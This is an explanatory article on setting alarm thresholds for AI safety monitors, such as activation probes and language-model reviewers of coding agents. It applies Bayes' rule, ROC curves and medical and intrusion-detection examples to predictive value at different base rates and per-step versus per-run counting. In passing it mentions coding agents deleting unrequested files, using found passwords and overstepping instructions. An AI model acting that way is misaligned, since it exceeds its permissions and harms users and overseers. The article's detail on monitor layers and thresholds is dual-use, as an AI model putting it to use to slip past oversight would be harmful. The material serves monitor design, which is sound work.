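# Setting alarm thresholds for AI monitors across populations with different base rates

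## What a monitor's threshold does

An AI monitor is a system that reads what an AI system or its user does and scores it for suspected harm, with higher scores meaning more suspicion. The material may be a chat in which someone asks for help with a weapon, or the log of a coding agent (a language model that runs commands on a computer by itself) deleting files that nobody told it to delete. Someone has to choose the threshold, which is the score above which a case raises an alarm. The operator blocks cases that raise an alarm or sends them to a further check, and lets the rest through.

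Monitors now cover much of what the leading models do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring across most of the company's internal and external deployments, including all internal deployments that use tools. Thresholds are hard to set across such different deployments because harmful cases are far more common in some than in others, and a threshold that engineers chose for one may work badly in another.

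### Where the score comes from

The cheapest kind of monitor is the activation probe. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one), and these numbers are its activations. A probe is a small classifier that engineers train on activations, using example texts that carry a label, harmful or benign. In the simplest version, the linear probe, the classifier multiplies each token's activations by a set of learned weights, adds up the products, and averages the results over the whole text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the decision as a comparison:

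σ(f(X) + b) > τ

Here X is the activations, f is the probe's calculation, b is a constant learned in training, σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and τ is the threshold. When the left side is larger than τ, the system can run a countermeasure instead of continuing the reply. The model produces its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. A second model of similar size that reads everything could double the computation.

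A few harmful lines in a very long document hardly change its average score, so Kramár and colleagues also build probes that take the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text. An operator needs some such rule to reduce many scores to one before applying a threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) therefore lists a score, an aggregation rule and a threshold as the three things an operator deploys.

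The other common design is a second language model that reads the transcript. In *Back to Basics* (2026), the monitor receives the user's task and some view of the agent's actions and tool outputs. It returns a suspicion score, and a run goes to a human supervisor only if its score is above the threshold.

Some language-model monitors return a yes or no instead of a number, and their threshold is set by the wording of the prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that receives the user's messages and the commands a coding agent is about to run. Its first pass gives a yes or no to blocking and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Whatever it flags goes through a second pass, with a prompt that asks for careful reasoning. Rewriting the first pass's instruction shifts the threshold, though less predictably than changing a number would. Other monitors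 can give grades. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses its own conversation after each reply and can include a priority level in the assessment. Priority levels are a coarse score, and an operator could set a threshold between any two of them.

Large deployments use monitors in layers, each with its own threshold. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. OpenAI uses probes, then a model-based reviewer, then an investigating agent, and in serious cases human responders, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. An alarm in the early layers uses some extra computing, while one in the last layers may wake an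 engineer, so OpenAI can tune its probes to catch as much as possible and accept the false alarms.

In all of these designs, the score only ranks cases by suspicion. It need not be a probability, so a probe score of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 does not by itself mean that the case has a 90% chance of being harmful. The units are also arbitrary, since doubling every score and the threshold would leave exactly the same cases raising alarms.

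### Four outcomes and the rates that come from them

Judging a threshold requires cases already known to be harmful or benign. For example, a monitor might be tested on 20,000 cases, half of them harmful, and raise an alarm on 8,000 of the harmful cases and 10 of the benign ones. Each case then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is harmful and whether the monitor raised an alarm.

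| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8,000 (true positives) | 2,000 (false negatives, or missed cases) | 10,000 |
| Benign | 10 (false positives, or false alarms) | 9,990 (true negatives) | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, which in this table is 8,000 out of 10,000, or 80%. Machine-learning researchers also call it recall or the true positive rate. The remaining 20% is the false negative rate. Specificity is the share of benign cases that raise no alarm, here 9,990 out of 10,000, or 99.9%. The false positive rate is the share of benign cases that raise an alarm, here 10 out of 10,000, or 0.1%, and it equals one minus specificity. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 10,000 out of 20,000, or 50%. Doctors call this prevalence.

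Sensitivity and the false positive rate are each calculated from a single row of the table. Removing nine-tenths of the harmful cases at random would shrink the top row to about 800 alarms and 200 misses, so sensitivity would still be about 80%. The bottom row would not change, so neither would the false positive rate. The base rate would fall from 50% to about 9%. This is why evaluators can measure both error rates on a test set whose proportion of harmful cases is very different from that of real traffic.

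A false positive rate of 0.1% means that one benign case in a thousand raises an alarm, not that one alarm in a thousand is false. The share of alarms that are for harmful cases is called the positive predictive value. It is calculated over all alarms, from both harmful and benign cases, so unlike the false positive rate, it depends on the base rate.

### Moving the threshold

One example monitor serves for all the arithmetic from here on. Its scores for benign cases follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its scores for harmful cases follow a second bell curve of the same width, centred on 3.93. Real scores are seldom so well behaved, but the two curves make every error rate easy to compute. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. At a threshold t,

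false positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)

sensitivity = 1 − Φ(t − 3.93)

If the threshold is 3.09 above the centre of the benign curve, only 0.1% of that curve lies above the threshold. The harmful curve's centre is 0.84 above the threshold, so about 80% of that curve lies above the threshold. These are the rates in the table of 20,000 cases.

The operator can slide the threshold along the scale, and both rates move together.

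| Threshold | False positive rate | Sensitivity | False alarms per 100,000 benign cases | Missed per 1,000 harmful cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10% | 99.6% | 10,000 | 4 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 94.5% | 1,000 | 55 |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 80% | 100 | 200 |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 58% | 10 | 417 |
| 4.26 | 0.001% | 37% | 1 | 629 |

Each step down the table cuts false alarms to a tenth, but sensitivity falls by more each time. Lowering the false positive rate from 10% to 1% reduces sensitivity by about 5 percentage points. The next tenfold cut reduces it by nearly 15 points, and the one after that by more than 20. The losses grow because a threshold of 1.28 is far out in the lower tail of the harmful scores, where there are few cases to miss. By 3.72 the threshold is close to the middle of those scores, and every small increase misses many more harmful cases.

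No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, because some benign cases score higher than some harmful ones. Only a better monitor can reduce this overlap. For the example to reach 95% sensitivity while keeping the false positive rate at 0.1%, the centre of the harmful scores would have to move from 3.93 to about 4.74. Better training data or a different probe might achieve this. The table alone isn't enough to choose the best threshold, which also depends on how serious missed cases and false alarms are, and on how many harmful and benign cases come in.

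### The ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots every possible threshold. Each threshold is one point, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1.

When the threshold is so high that nothing raises an alarm, both rates are zero and the point sits in the bottom left corner. As the threshold comes down, the example monitor's curve climbs almost vertically, reaching a height of 0.80 one thousandth of the way across and 0.945 at one hundredth. Then it bends and runs just under the top edge to the top right corner, where every case raises an alarm. A monitor that flagged cases at random would trace the straight diagonal between the same two corners, since it would flag harmful and benign cases at the same rate. A perfect monitor would go straight up the left edge and then along the top.

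This plot does not show the base rate. Each axis measures a share within one group, harmful cases on one axis and benign cases on the other, so the curve shows how well the monitor separates the groups but not their relative sizes.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, the AUROC, which is 0.5 for the coin toss and 1 for a perfect monitor. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn harmful case scores higher than a randomly drawn benign one, with a tie counting as half. For the example monitor, whose scores follow two bell curves of equal width, it is Φ(3.93/√2), or about 0.997.

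At a threshold of 3.09, the same monitor misses one harmful case in five, even though that number seems close to perfect. Gao explains that the full area includes many thresholds that an alarm policy will never use. False positive rates below 0.1% take up only the first thousandth of the plot's width, and the rest of the plot contributes nearly all of the area. An operator screening millions of benign cases may have to keep the false positive rate below 0.1%.

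Two monitors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of harmful cases at a low false positive rate, so an operator can't choose between them on AUROC alone. Suppose a second monitor has the same benign scores as the example monitor, but its harmful scores centre on 3.11 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its AUROC is also about 0.997. At a threshold of 3.09, both monitors have a false positive rate of 0.1%, but the second catches just over half of the harmful cases, while the example monitor catches 80%.

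### One monitor, three populations

Here, a population is a defined stream of cases that a monitor scores. The example monitor scores three populations, with base rates chosen for illustration.

| Population | Base rate | Harmful cases per million | Benign cases per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 999,990 |
| A company's coding agents | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 |
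| Test set | 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 500,000 |

The test set looks artificial next to the others because measuring sensitivity requires harmful cases, preferably hundreds. A random sample of 100,000 consumer chats would contain about one, so collecting 500 by random sampling would mean reading and labeling some 50 million chats. Evaluators instead gather or write harmful examples and mix them with benign ones in whatever proportion suits the measurement.

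Because the cases a monitor is meant to catch are so rare in use, it also can't be graded by how often it is right. If the threshold were so high that no case raised an alarm, the monitor would classify 99.999% of consumer chats correctly and catch nothing. With the same threshold, it would be right on half of the test set.

Suppose an engineer sets the threshold at 3.09 on the test set, where it gives 80% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate, then uses the monitor on consumer chat and the coding agents. If harmful cases have the same distribution of scores in all three populations, and so do benign cases, both rates stay the same. Even then, one threshold may not suit all three. An alarm may call for a very different response where harm is 500 or 50,000 times rarer than in the test set, and a tradeoff between misses and false alarms that made sense in one population may be a poor one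 in another. The scores may also differ between populations. Coding agents routinely delete files, handle passwords and open network connections as part of honest work, and a monitor could easily score that work higher than a chat about a recipe.

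## What an alarm means at different base rates

If the engineer leaves the threshold at 3.09 and the example monitor's error rates are the same in all three populations, the monitor raises an alarm on 80% of harmful cases and 0.1% of benign ones. The probability that a flagged case is harmful is then 99.9% in the test set, 44% among the coding agents, and 0.8% in consumer chat.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

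Sensitivity is the probability of an alarm when the case is harmful. The reviewer needs the reverse, the probability that the case is harmful when there is an alarm, and Bayes' rule connects the two. Write P(alarm | harmful) for sensitivity, P(alarm | benign) for the false positive rate and P(harmful) for the base rate. Then

P(harmful | alarm) = P(harmful) × P(alarm | harmful) / P(alarm)

P(benign | alarm) = P(benign) × P(alarm | benign) / P(alarm)

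Both lines have the same divisor, the share of all cases that raise an alarm. It cancels when we divide one line by the other:

P(harmful | alarm) / P(benign | alarm) = [P(harmful) / P(benign)] × [P(alarm | harmful) / P(alarm | benign)]

The odds of something are the probability that it is so divided by the probability that it is not. Odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, correspond to a probability of 20%, and in general odds of o correspond to a probability of o / (1 + o). The equation therefore says

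odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio of an alarm

This likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, and it measures how many times more likely an alarm is for a harmful case than for a benign one. For the example monitor, it is 0.80 / 0.001, or 800. Among the coding agents, one case in 1,000 is harmful, so the odds of harm before an alarm are 1 to 999. Multiplying these odds by 800 gives about 0.8 to 1, so the probability that a case is harmful after an alarm is 0.8 / 1.8, or 44%.

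Out of a million consumer chats, 10 are harmful and 8 of those raise an alarm, while the 999,990 benign chats produce about 1,000 false alarms. The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are for harmful chats, is therefore about 8 out of 1,008.

| Population | Odds before an alarm | Odds after an alarm | True alarms per million cases | False alarms per million cases | Positive predictive value |
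|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | 1 to 99,999 | 1 to 125 | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Coding agents | 1 to 999 | 0.8 to 1 | 800 | 999 | 44% |
| Test set | 1 to 1 | 800 to 1 | 400,000 | 500 | 99.9% |

An alarm is equally strong evidence in every row, since it always multiplies the odds that a case is harmful by 800. In consumer chat, those odds start so low that an alarm raises them to only 1 to 125. An alarm from this monitor is more likely right than wrong only where more than about one case in 800 is harmful.

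Even accurate medical tests can also give mostly false positives when a disease is rare. *Evaluation of the comparative accuracy of the complement fixation test* compares blood tests for glanders, a bacterial disease of horses. Three of the tests had likelihood ratios between 159 and 217. At a prevalence of 3%, between 83% and 87% of their positive results would be correct. At 0.1%, the base rate of the coding agents here, only 14% to 18% would be correct.

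An alarm with a predictive value of 0.8% can still be useful. Someone looking for harmful chats would have to read 100,000 at random to find one, but only about 126 if they read chats that raised an alarm. The alarm therefore greatly reduces the number of chats that an automatic second check has to process. But an alarm would be a terrible basis for closing accounts, because more than 99 in 100 of the affected users would have done nothing wrong.

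The odds form also makes it simple to add a second check, because the odds after the alarm become the odds before the check. If the second check has a likelihood ratio of 20, odds of 0.8 among the coding agents become odds of 16, or a probability of 94%. In consumer chat, odds of 1 to 125 become 20 to 125, or 14%. The likelihood ratio has to be measured on cases that have already raised an alarm, because benign cases that fool a probe may also fool a language model, and a ratio measured on ordinary traffic would then be too high.

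### When a case raises no alarm

The negative predictive value is the share of cases without an alarm that are benign. The likelihood ratio for no alarm is the probability of no alarm in a harmful case divided by the probability of no alarm in a benign one, which is 0.20 / 0.999, or about 0.2. The absence of an alarm therefore reduces the odds of harm to about a fifth of their prior value.

| Population | Harmful cases missed per million | Benign cases passed per million | Negative predictive value | The same if no case ever raised an alarm |
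|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | 2 | 998,990 | 99.9998% | 99.999% |
| Coding agents | 200 | 998,001 | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| Test set | 100,000 | 499,500 | 83.3% | 50% |

The monitor looks worst in the test set and nearly perfect in consumer chat, yet it misses one harmful case in five in both. The last column shows why. Where harmful cases are rare, a monitor that never raised an alarm would have almost as high a negative predictive value, just as it would classify almost as large a share of cases correctly. A high negative predictive value is reassuring about a single chat picked at random but nearly useless for judging the monitor. An operator who wants to know how much harm gets through should ask for the sensitivity and the number of missed cases.

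### Alarms just above the threshold

The likelihood ratio of 800 is for alarms as a group, from those that barely exceed 3.09 to those far above it. A reviewer can usually see the score as well, and the score is extra information. The likelihood ratio of one exact score s is the height of the harmful curve at s divided by the height of the benign curve at the same place. For the example's two bell curves this works out as

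likelihood ratio of score s = exp(3.93 × s − 7.72)

At a score of 3.09, the likelihood ratio is about 83, roughly a tenth of the ratio for all alarms. Among the coding agents, multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by 83 gives an alarm just above the threshold about an 8% probability of being right, compared with 44% for all alarms. In consumer chat, an alarm just above the threshold has about one chance in 1,200 of being for a harmful case.

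*The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) shows that both ratios are slopes on the ROC curve. The ratio for an alarm is the slope of a straight line from the bottom left corner to the threshold's point. That line rises 0.80 while it moves 0.001 to the right, so its slope is 800. The ratio for a score exactly at the threshold is the slope of the curve itself at that point, where it is much flatter, with a slope of 83. According to the paper, medical authors have long confused the two. In its example, doctors diagnose diabetes at a fasting blood sugar of 98 mg/dL or more. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 12.0, but a reading of exactly 98 has one of only 2.68. If one person in ten has diabetes, a positive result raises the probability to 57%, while a reading of exactly 98 raises it to about 23%.

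The alarms nearest the threshold are the weakest evidence of harm only if the likelihood ratio keeps rising with the score. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) proves that this condition is equivalent to the ROC curve being concave, which means it never gets steeper from left to right. The example monitor meets this condition, but the rival monitor with the same AUROC fails it because its harmful scores bunch tightly around 3.11. Very few of its harmful cases score as high as 4.15, so its likelihood ratio peaks at about that score and then falls.

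In practice it is hard to measure the slope of a curve at one point, since only a handful of test cases score very close to it. Bands of scores are easier. For a million coding-agent cases, the alarms divide up like this:

| Score | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are for harmful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.09 to 3.72 | 217 | 899 | 19% |
| 3.72 to 4.26 | 212 | 90 | 70% |
| Above 4.26 | 371 | 10 | 97% |
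| All alarms | 800 | 999 | 44% |

An operator with these numbers might send alarms in the top band straight to an engineer and those in the bottom band to an automatic check. Treating all 1,799 alarms alike would discard most of the information in the scores.

With a low threshold, the weakest alarms can be evidence that a case is benign. If the example's threshold were 1.28, where the false positive rate is 10%, alarms as a whole would have a likelihood ratio of about 10. But a score of exactly 1.28 is about 15 times more probable for a benign case than for a harmful one. Fierz and Bossuyt (2021), in *Likelihood Ratio Approach and Clinical Interpretation of Laboratory Tests*, describe the same pattern in an automated antibody test for rheumatic diseases. Results at the manufacturer's cutoff for a positive were ten times more likely in people without such a disease than in people with one.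 They think clinicians often read too much into results near a cutoff.

### Why the false positive rate matters most

Predictive value depends on sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, so if a monitor already catches 80% of harmful cases, raising its sensitivity can multiply the odds that an alarm is correct by at most 1.25. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its current value multiplies those odds by ten, and further cuts may be possible.

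| Change to the example monitor | Predictive value, consumer chat | Predictive value, coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 44% |
| Sensitivity rises from 80% to 100% | 1.0% | 50% |
| False positive rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01% | 7.4% | 89% |

Both changes require a better monitor. An operator who can only adjust the threshold has to give up some sensitivity. Raising the threshold to 3.72 also gives a false positive rate of 0.01%, but sensitivity drops to 58%. Predictive value still rises to 5.5% in consumer chat and 85% among the coding agents, because the loss of sensitivity is small compared with the tenfold drop in false alarms. Improving sensitivity can also raise predictive value a lot when sensitivity starts low, since a monitor that catches only 5% of harmful cases has room for a twentyfold gain. Operators shouldn't maximize predictive value alone, because a threshold high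 enough to make nearly every alarm correct would also miss nearly every harmful case. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

When a more sensitive test is less specific, the number of extra false positives for each additional case found also depends on the base rate. In *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats (2012) compared two blood tests for latent tuberculosis, one with 81% sensitivity and 99% specificity and the other with 88% and 86%. Switching to the more sensitive test would produce 37.7 extra false positives for each additional infection found in the United States, where they put prevalence at 4.7%, and 1.5 in the Ivory Coast, where they put it at 54.6%. They held the tests' error rates constant across countries to isolate the effect of prevalence, which they acknowledge is artificial.

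*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) examines this problem in computer security. Its example is a hypothetical small site with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer who also has other work. The site's computers write a million audit records a day. Axelsson assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in 10 records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000, twice that of consumer chat in the running example.

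With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that caught every intrusion would have a predictive value of 66%. At a more realistic sensitivity of 70%, the predictive value is 58%, so missing almost a third of intrusions lowers it by only eight points. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the predictive value is about 2% even if the detector catches every intrusion. If each group of 10 records counts as one event, that is 100 false alarms a day against two real ones, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms at that rate. The absence of an alarm is almost always correct at any sensitivity, which Axelsson calls the base-rate fallacy in reverse.

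Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms rather than its ability to recognize intrusions. Several detectors that other researchers had tested by then had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for the imagined site, though a few came close. The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are uncertain. Axelsson had no measured rate of intrusions and called the probabilities subjective. The model has only one kind of intrusion, and Axelsson chose 10 records as the unit for convenience. Axelsson also had no experiment on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, and relied instead on studies of power stations and other industrial plants, which seemed to show that most operators have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false.

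A monitor for consumer chat faces much the same numbers as Axelsson's site, where the imagined officer gives up at a false positive rate of 0.1%, even though that rate sounds excellent on a test set. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, finds that people in security still lack a clear idea of how low the false alarm rate has to be.

### How people misread alarms

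The base-rate fallacy is judging a result by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the condition is. In 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked 60 students, residents and senior physicians at Harvard how likely someone who tests positive is to have a disease, if it affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. According to NEJM, which published the study, 11 of the 60 gave the correct answer, 2%, and 27 answered 95%. Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues (2014) returned to the problem in *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*. Only six of their 25 senior physicians got it right, and 95% was again the most common answer, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*.

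The wrong answer in those surveys is the test's specificity. A larger study counts that mistake separately from mistaking sensitivity for predictive value. Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues (2023), in *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, asked 681 French-speaking medical students, residents and physicians for the predictive value of a Covid test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The correct answer was 26%, and 15% of the participants came within five points of it. Another 38% answered within a point of the sensitivity, and 11% within a point of the specificity. Three-quarters of those who answered a separate question had picked the right definition of predictive value, so knowing the definition is evidently not enough to estimate the value correctly.

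More medical training does not seem to prevent this. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 students of psychology and medicine. Depending on the problem, 65% to 93% of the answers were wrong, and the physicians did not do significantly better than the students on a score that also took confidence into account. Specialists and senior physicians did better than residents, but there were only 11 residents. In *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, Whiting, Davenport and colleagues (2015) reviewed 24 studies and found that the share of correct answers ranged from 0% to 61%, and that people mostly erred by overestimating the probability of disease.

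Giving counts instead of percentages helps somewhat. When Lakhlifi and colleagues wrote that 36 out of 40 patients with the disease tested positive, instead of giving a sensitivity of 90%, the share of correct answers rose from 9% to 21%. That is still poor, and *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* cites a meta-analysis in which 76% of participants failed even with counts. It's probably safer to do the calculation for reviewers and show them "about 8 of every 1,000 alarms here are for harmful chats". If they see only "80% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity", they could easily make the same errors as the physicians.

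It is uncertain how far this carries over to people who review AI alarms. A quiz supplies the base rate, which an operator often has to estimate. On the other hand, reviewers who work through alarms all day learn how many are false and may form a realistic view without any formula. The danger is that they stop taking alarms seriously, as Axelsson worried.

### One company's count of its alarms

Snowflake, a company that sells cloud data services, has published its own account of such a review. Its detector analyzes the whole sequence of an AI agent's actions for signs of misuse, mainly by people who direct an agent to do something unauthorized. Snowflake's reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions from a fixed snapshot of its internal data, checking the original requests, what the agents did and whether anyone had authorized it.

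| Finding | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 |
| Candidate | 2 |
| Needs more context | 26 |
| Authorized engineering or security work | 561 |

The positive predictive value was 3.4% counting only confirmed cases, and would have been 8% if every unresolved session had turned out to be harmful. Most of the false alarms came from honest work that involves steps similar to those of an attack, such as defensive security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. According to Snowflake, the model's confidence was a poor substitute for knowing the context.

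A predictive value of 3.4% can come from a good detector or a crude one, depending on how rare harmful sessions are. A monitor with a likelihood ratio of 800 would produce it if about one session in 22,000 were harmful, and a monitor with a likelihood ratio of 10 would produce it if one in 280 were. Snowflake does not report how many sessions the detector screened to arrive at the 610, which one would need to know to tell these cases apart.

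The review also leaves the number of missed cases unknown, because people read only the sessions that the detector picked. The 21 confirmed cases might be 80% of 26 harmful sessions or 10% of 210. Snowflake discloses this selection and does not present the results as accuracy in production. To find the missed cases, reviewers would have to read sessions that raised no alarm. If harmful sessions are as rare among those as in the running example, reviewers would have to read thousands to find even one.

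## Deciding what counts as a case and how common cases are

An operator has to decide what counts as a case before measuring anything, because the base rate and error rates depend on that choice. Snowflake's reviewers counted sessions, but they could have counted single commands or the people who gave the agents their instructions. A coding agent may take 200 steps in one run, and a monitor can score each step.

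The natural unit to count is whatever the response to an alarm applies to. An operator whose monitor blocks commands needs rates per command, one who sends whole runs to a reviewer needs rates per run, and one who closes accounts needs rates per user. Operators also need a rule for what counts as one command. Anthropic's classifier for coding agents, for example, treats several chained commands as one action, so an agent can't hide a dangerous command among harmless ones.

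Base rates can differ severalfold depending on the unit counted. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages do. For unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the estimates are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. One such message in a week is enough to count a user, however many ordinary messages that person sends. Pinterest instead measures the share of views that go to forbidden content, so an image that nobody sees adds nothing to the rate (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, 2026).

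### How false alarms add up over a run

Suppose the example monitor scores each step of a run separately and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of benign steps. If the steps are independent, a run of 200 benign steps passes without an alarm only when all 200 do, so

share of benign runs with a false alarm = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^200 ≈ 18%

Suppose also that one run in 1,000 is harmful, and that each harmful run contains a single harmful step.

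| Unit | Cases in a million runs | Base rate | False positive rate | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 200 million | 1 in 200,000 | 0.1% | 80% | 0.4% |
| Run | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 84% | 0.5% |

Sensitivity per run is slightly above 80% because a false alarm on a harmless step sometimes flags a harmful run. The 44% predictive value calculated earlier for the coding agents holds only if 0.1% is the false positive rate per run. An engineer who combined error rates per step with a base rate per run would also get 44%, but the true figure would be about half a percent.

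Lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% per run would require a rate of 0.0005% per step. That means raising the threshold from 3.09 to 4.42, at which the monitor would catch only 31% of harmful steps.

The share of benign runs with a false alarm is close to its highest when the steps are independent. But an agent that spends an hour repairing a login system handles passwords repeatedly, and if one of those steps triggers a false alarm, the next one probably will too. Correlation doesn't change the average of 0.2 false alarms per run, but it concentrates them in fewer runs. If the 200 steps formed 20 groups of 10, and all the steps in a group had the same score, only 2% of benign runs would have a false alarm, and most of those would have ten. If all 200 steps had the same score, only 0.1% of benign runs would have one.

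Repeated tests can be nearly independent, as in breast cancer screening. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho, Bissell and colleagues, 2022) analyzed almost three million mammograms from the United States. Of the annual digital mammograms, 8.2% led doctors to recall a woman who turned out not to have cancer. The study estimated that 56.3% of women screened annually for ten years would have at least one such recall, close to the 57.5% given by the independence formula. But among women in their forties, the ten-year figure ranged from 40% to 74% depending on breast density. Some people therefore accumulate false alarms much faster than others, as a user who works in computer security could. Mammograms are also a year apart, while an agent's steps may be seconds apart and part of the same task, so 18% is probably too high for most real runs of 200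 steps.

False alarms can still accumulate across steps until a monitor is useless. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had language models look for errors in 237 worked solutions to hard physics problems. In one condition, monitors saw each solution one step at a time, and a single flag counted against the whole solution. The weakest monitor flagged about 82% of the error-free solutions, and the best flagged about 3%. The step-by-step monitors also missed slightly more of the flawed solutions than monitors that saw everything at once. Because the step-by-step monitors couldn't see later steps, accumulation explains only part of the difference between the two conditions.

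How much a false alarm disrupts work also depends on whether it stops a single action or a whole session. Anthropic measured its classifier per action and found that it mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. If actions were independent, a session with 100 of them would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one mistaken block. Anthropic makes this tolerable by letting the agent try another approach after a block, and the session goes to a human only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. The same classifier would be far more disruptive if every block ended the session.

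An operator can limit false alarms per run without guessing how correlated the steps are. *E-valuator* (2025) sets the threshold from the highest score that each successful run reaches at any step. A long run has more chances to reach a high score, and correlated steps give it fewer, so these maximum scores already reflect both effects. The runs used to set the threshold have to resemble those in deployment, including in length.

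### The same hospital alerts, counted twice

Many hospitals run software that watches for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One widely used model calculates a new score for every patient every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the model on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, counting first by stay and then by prediction. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays.

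| | Per hospital stay | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | about 4% |
| False alarms for each true one | 6 | 24 |

For the count by stay, the researchers took one score from each patient. This was the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, if the patient never developed sepsis, the highest score of the whole stay. For the other count, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight hours, repeating this every hour.

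Tuttle and colleagues argue that the count by stay is biased. It ignores false alarms that came days before a patient developed sepsis. Patients without sepsis also stayed for a median of only 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, so they had little time to set off a false alarm. And ward staff can't pick out the eight hours before sepsis begins, because they don't yet know when it will begin. The count by prediction is closer to what a doctor sees, but its numbers would change if the window were not eight hours.

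Evaluators of AI agents can easily make the same mistake. If they score a harmful run on only the steps just before the harmful act, but a benign run on all its steps, they leave out every alarm that came too early to be useful. It is safer to score both kinds of run by the same rule, using only the information the monitor would have had at the time.

Combining repeated alarms into one case can also make the alarms less accurate. Hospitals often mute a patient's alarms for some hours after the first. When the researchers simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alarms silenced later ones that would have been correct. An operator who shows reviewers only the first alarm from each agent run would take a similar risk.

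### What counts as harmful

The base rate also depends on where the operator draws the line between harmful and benign. Doctors have several official definitions of sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three of them to the same 198,494 hospital visits. They used a version of the same model that they had trained on their own hospitals' records. For each definition, they report results at a threshold that balances sensitivity against false positives. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

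| Definition | Main use | Base rate | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Likelihood ratio of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 4.3 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 6.0 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 3.1 |

The model is best at separating patients with sepsis from those without it under the SEP-1 definition, and an alarm is also the strongest evidence of sepsis under that definition. Its predictive value is highest under Sepsis-3, though, because that definition counts more than twice as many patients as having sepsis. Someone comparing two sepsis models by their published predictive values could therefore conclude that one is better when the studies only defined sepsis differently.

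Definitions of harm for AI monitors are less settled than those for sepsis. A coding agent may use a password it found in a file, without permission but without doing any damage. If such runs count as harmful, the base rate goes up and some false alarms become true ones, although the monitor's scores stay the same. OpenAI's two suicide estimates also use different definitions. Its estimate of 0.15% of weekly users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while its estimate of 0.05% of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The ratio between the two therefore reflects a difference in definition as well as in unit. OpenAI warns that when events are this rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change the numbers.

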